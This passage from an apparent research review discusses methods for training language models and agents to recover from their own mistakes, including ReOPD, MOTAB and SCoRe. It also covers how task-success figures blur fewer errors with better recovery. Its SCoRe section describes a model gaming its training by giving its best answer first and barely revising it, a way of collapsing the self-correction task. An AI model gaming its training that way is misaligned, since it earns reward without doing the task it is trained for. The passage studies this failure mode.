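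This is hard to reconcile with the idea that students need practice in their own error states. ReOPD gives them almost none, because every earlier action in the history is the teacher's. It mainly teaches the student to avoid mistakes when the earlier steps are sound. If that is enough to match training on the student's own runs, either avoiding mistakes matters more than recovering from them in these tasks, or the teacher's advice on the student's runs is poor enough to cancel the benefit of training on more relevant states.

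Wang and colleagues' method, MOTAB, aims to teach the student to recover from its own mistakes, using corrections that the teacher generates without those mistakes in its context. The student reasons until the teacher assigns a step too low a probability, with a looser limit where the teacher's own predictions are uncertain. MOTAB then finds the step at which the probability fell most sharply, and the teacher writes a correct continuation from just before that step. The training text consists of the student's flawed reasoning, a word such as "However", and the teacher's continuation.

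The format is close to Wu and colleagues' format for planted errors, except that the student made these mistakes itself. With a Qwen3-4B student, removing the flawed reasoning from the training text lowered accuracy on one set of 30 competition problems from 34.2% to 32.1%. Having the teacher intervene at the flagged step, without looking back at earlier steps, lowered it to 30.8%. With eight attempts per problem, these drops amount to five and eight answers out of 240. In a separate comparison with smaller models, MOTAB and a form of on-policy distillation scored almost the same on these problems, at 33.8% and 32.9%. If the teacher's poor advice had seriously hurt distillation there, MOTAB's lead should have been larger.

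### Corrections written in advance

Before these studies, developers often tried to teach models to correct their mistakes using a fixed set of wrong answers, each followed by a right one. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) examined why this tends to fail. Their model answered a maths problem, was told to check its work, and answered again without any hint about whether its first answer was right.

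Supervised training on corrections collected in advance had two problems. The first was a distribution shift: as training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first answers written by the original model, but worse at correcting its own new first answers. The second was that a model can do well in training by giving its best answer first and then barely changing it. Practice on its own answers didn't solve the second problem, since the model also learned to repeat its first answer under plain reinforcement learning on both attempts.

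Their method, SCoRe, therefore has two stages. The first rewards correct second answers while keeping the model's first answers close to the original model's, so that there are still mistakes to correct. The second rewards correct answers on both attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse. On a standard set of maths problems, the original Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy fell by 11.2 percentage points between its first and second answers, whereas after SCoRe training it rose by 4.4 points.

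Most of that 15.6-point improvement came from the model no longer changing right answers to wrong ones. The share of wrong first answers that it corrected rose more modestly, from about one in ten to about one in seven. This is one of the few measurements of how training changes a model's recovery from the mistakes it currently makes, but it covers only a single correction to a maths answer, where the model has no files to restore and no long run of later work to abandon.

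### Fewer mistakes or better recovery

Most of the agent studies report only how many tasks the agent completes. That number rises both when the agent makes fewer serious mistakes and when it recovers from more of them. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 80% of its runs, recovers from 20% of those mistakes and completes every other run. Its success rate is then 36%, the score that Lauffer and colleagues' student model reached when trained on expert runs alone. The rate rises to 39% if the agent recovers from 23.75% of its mistakes instead of 20%, or if it makes a serious mistake in 76.25% of runs instead of 80%. Training on expert corrections could produce either change, because the corrections include the expert's good decisions after prefixes with no serious mistake as well as its repairs.

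In Lauffer and colleagues' study, a language model sorted the failed runs by cause. About 9% of them ended without a submission because the agent was stuck in a loop, both after training on 3,000 expert runs and after training on the equal mixture of corrections and expert runs. Getting out of a loop is a clear case of recovery, and on this measure training with corrections did no better than cloning.

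Li and colleagues' results are more encouraging for an agent that edits the wrong file. From their figures, about 18% of all tasks ended with a patch to the wrong file after supervised training, 14% after mixing by turn and 11% when the student started and the teacher finished. The last method gives the most practice at taking over from a long wrong start, so better recovery may have contributed. But the agents may also have chosen the right file more often in the first place. (Their figures on loops are unusable. They report that 44.3% of the on-policy distillation runs without a submission ended in a repetitive loop, but there were only seven such runs, and no whole number out of seven gives that percentage.)

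Zhang and colleagues' adapted teacher is the clearest sign that recovery from errors can improve separately from the ability to solve problems from the start. Its accuracy after student prefixes rose by 18 to 25 points while its accuracy on fresh problems fell by 6.6 points, so it can't simply have become better at maths. A test of task success alone would have shown only the fall. However, the teacher learned to handle another model's errors, and nobody measured whether it also got better at recovering from its own.

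To measure whether training helps an agent recover from its own mistakes, developers would have to collect new mistakes from the trained agent and compare its recovery rate on them with the untrained agent's rate on its own. Restarting both agents from one shared set of mistakes compares their skill on equal terms, but it can mislead if the set comes from the untrained agent. In Kumar and colleagues' supervised experiment, such a test would have shown steady improvement while the model was getting worse at correcting the answers it actually gave.
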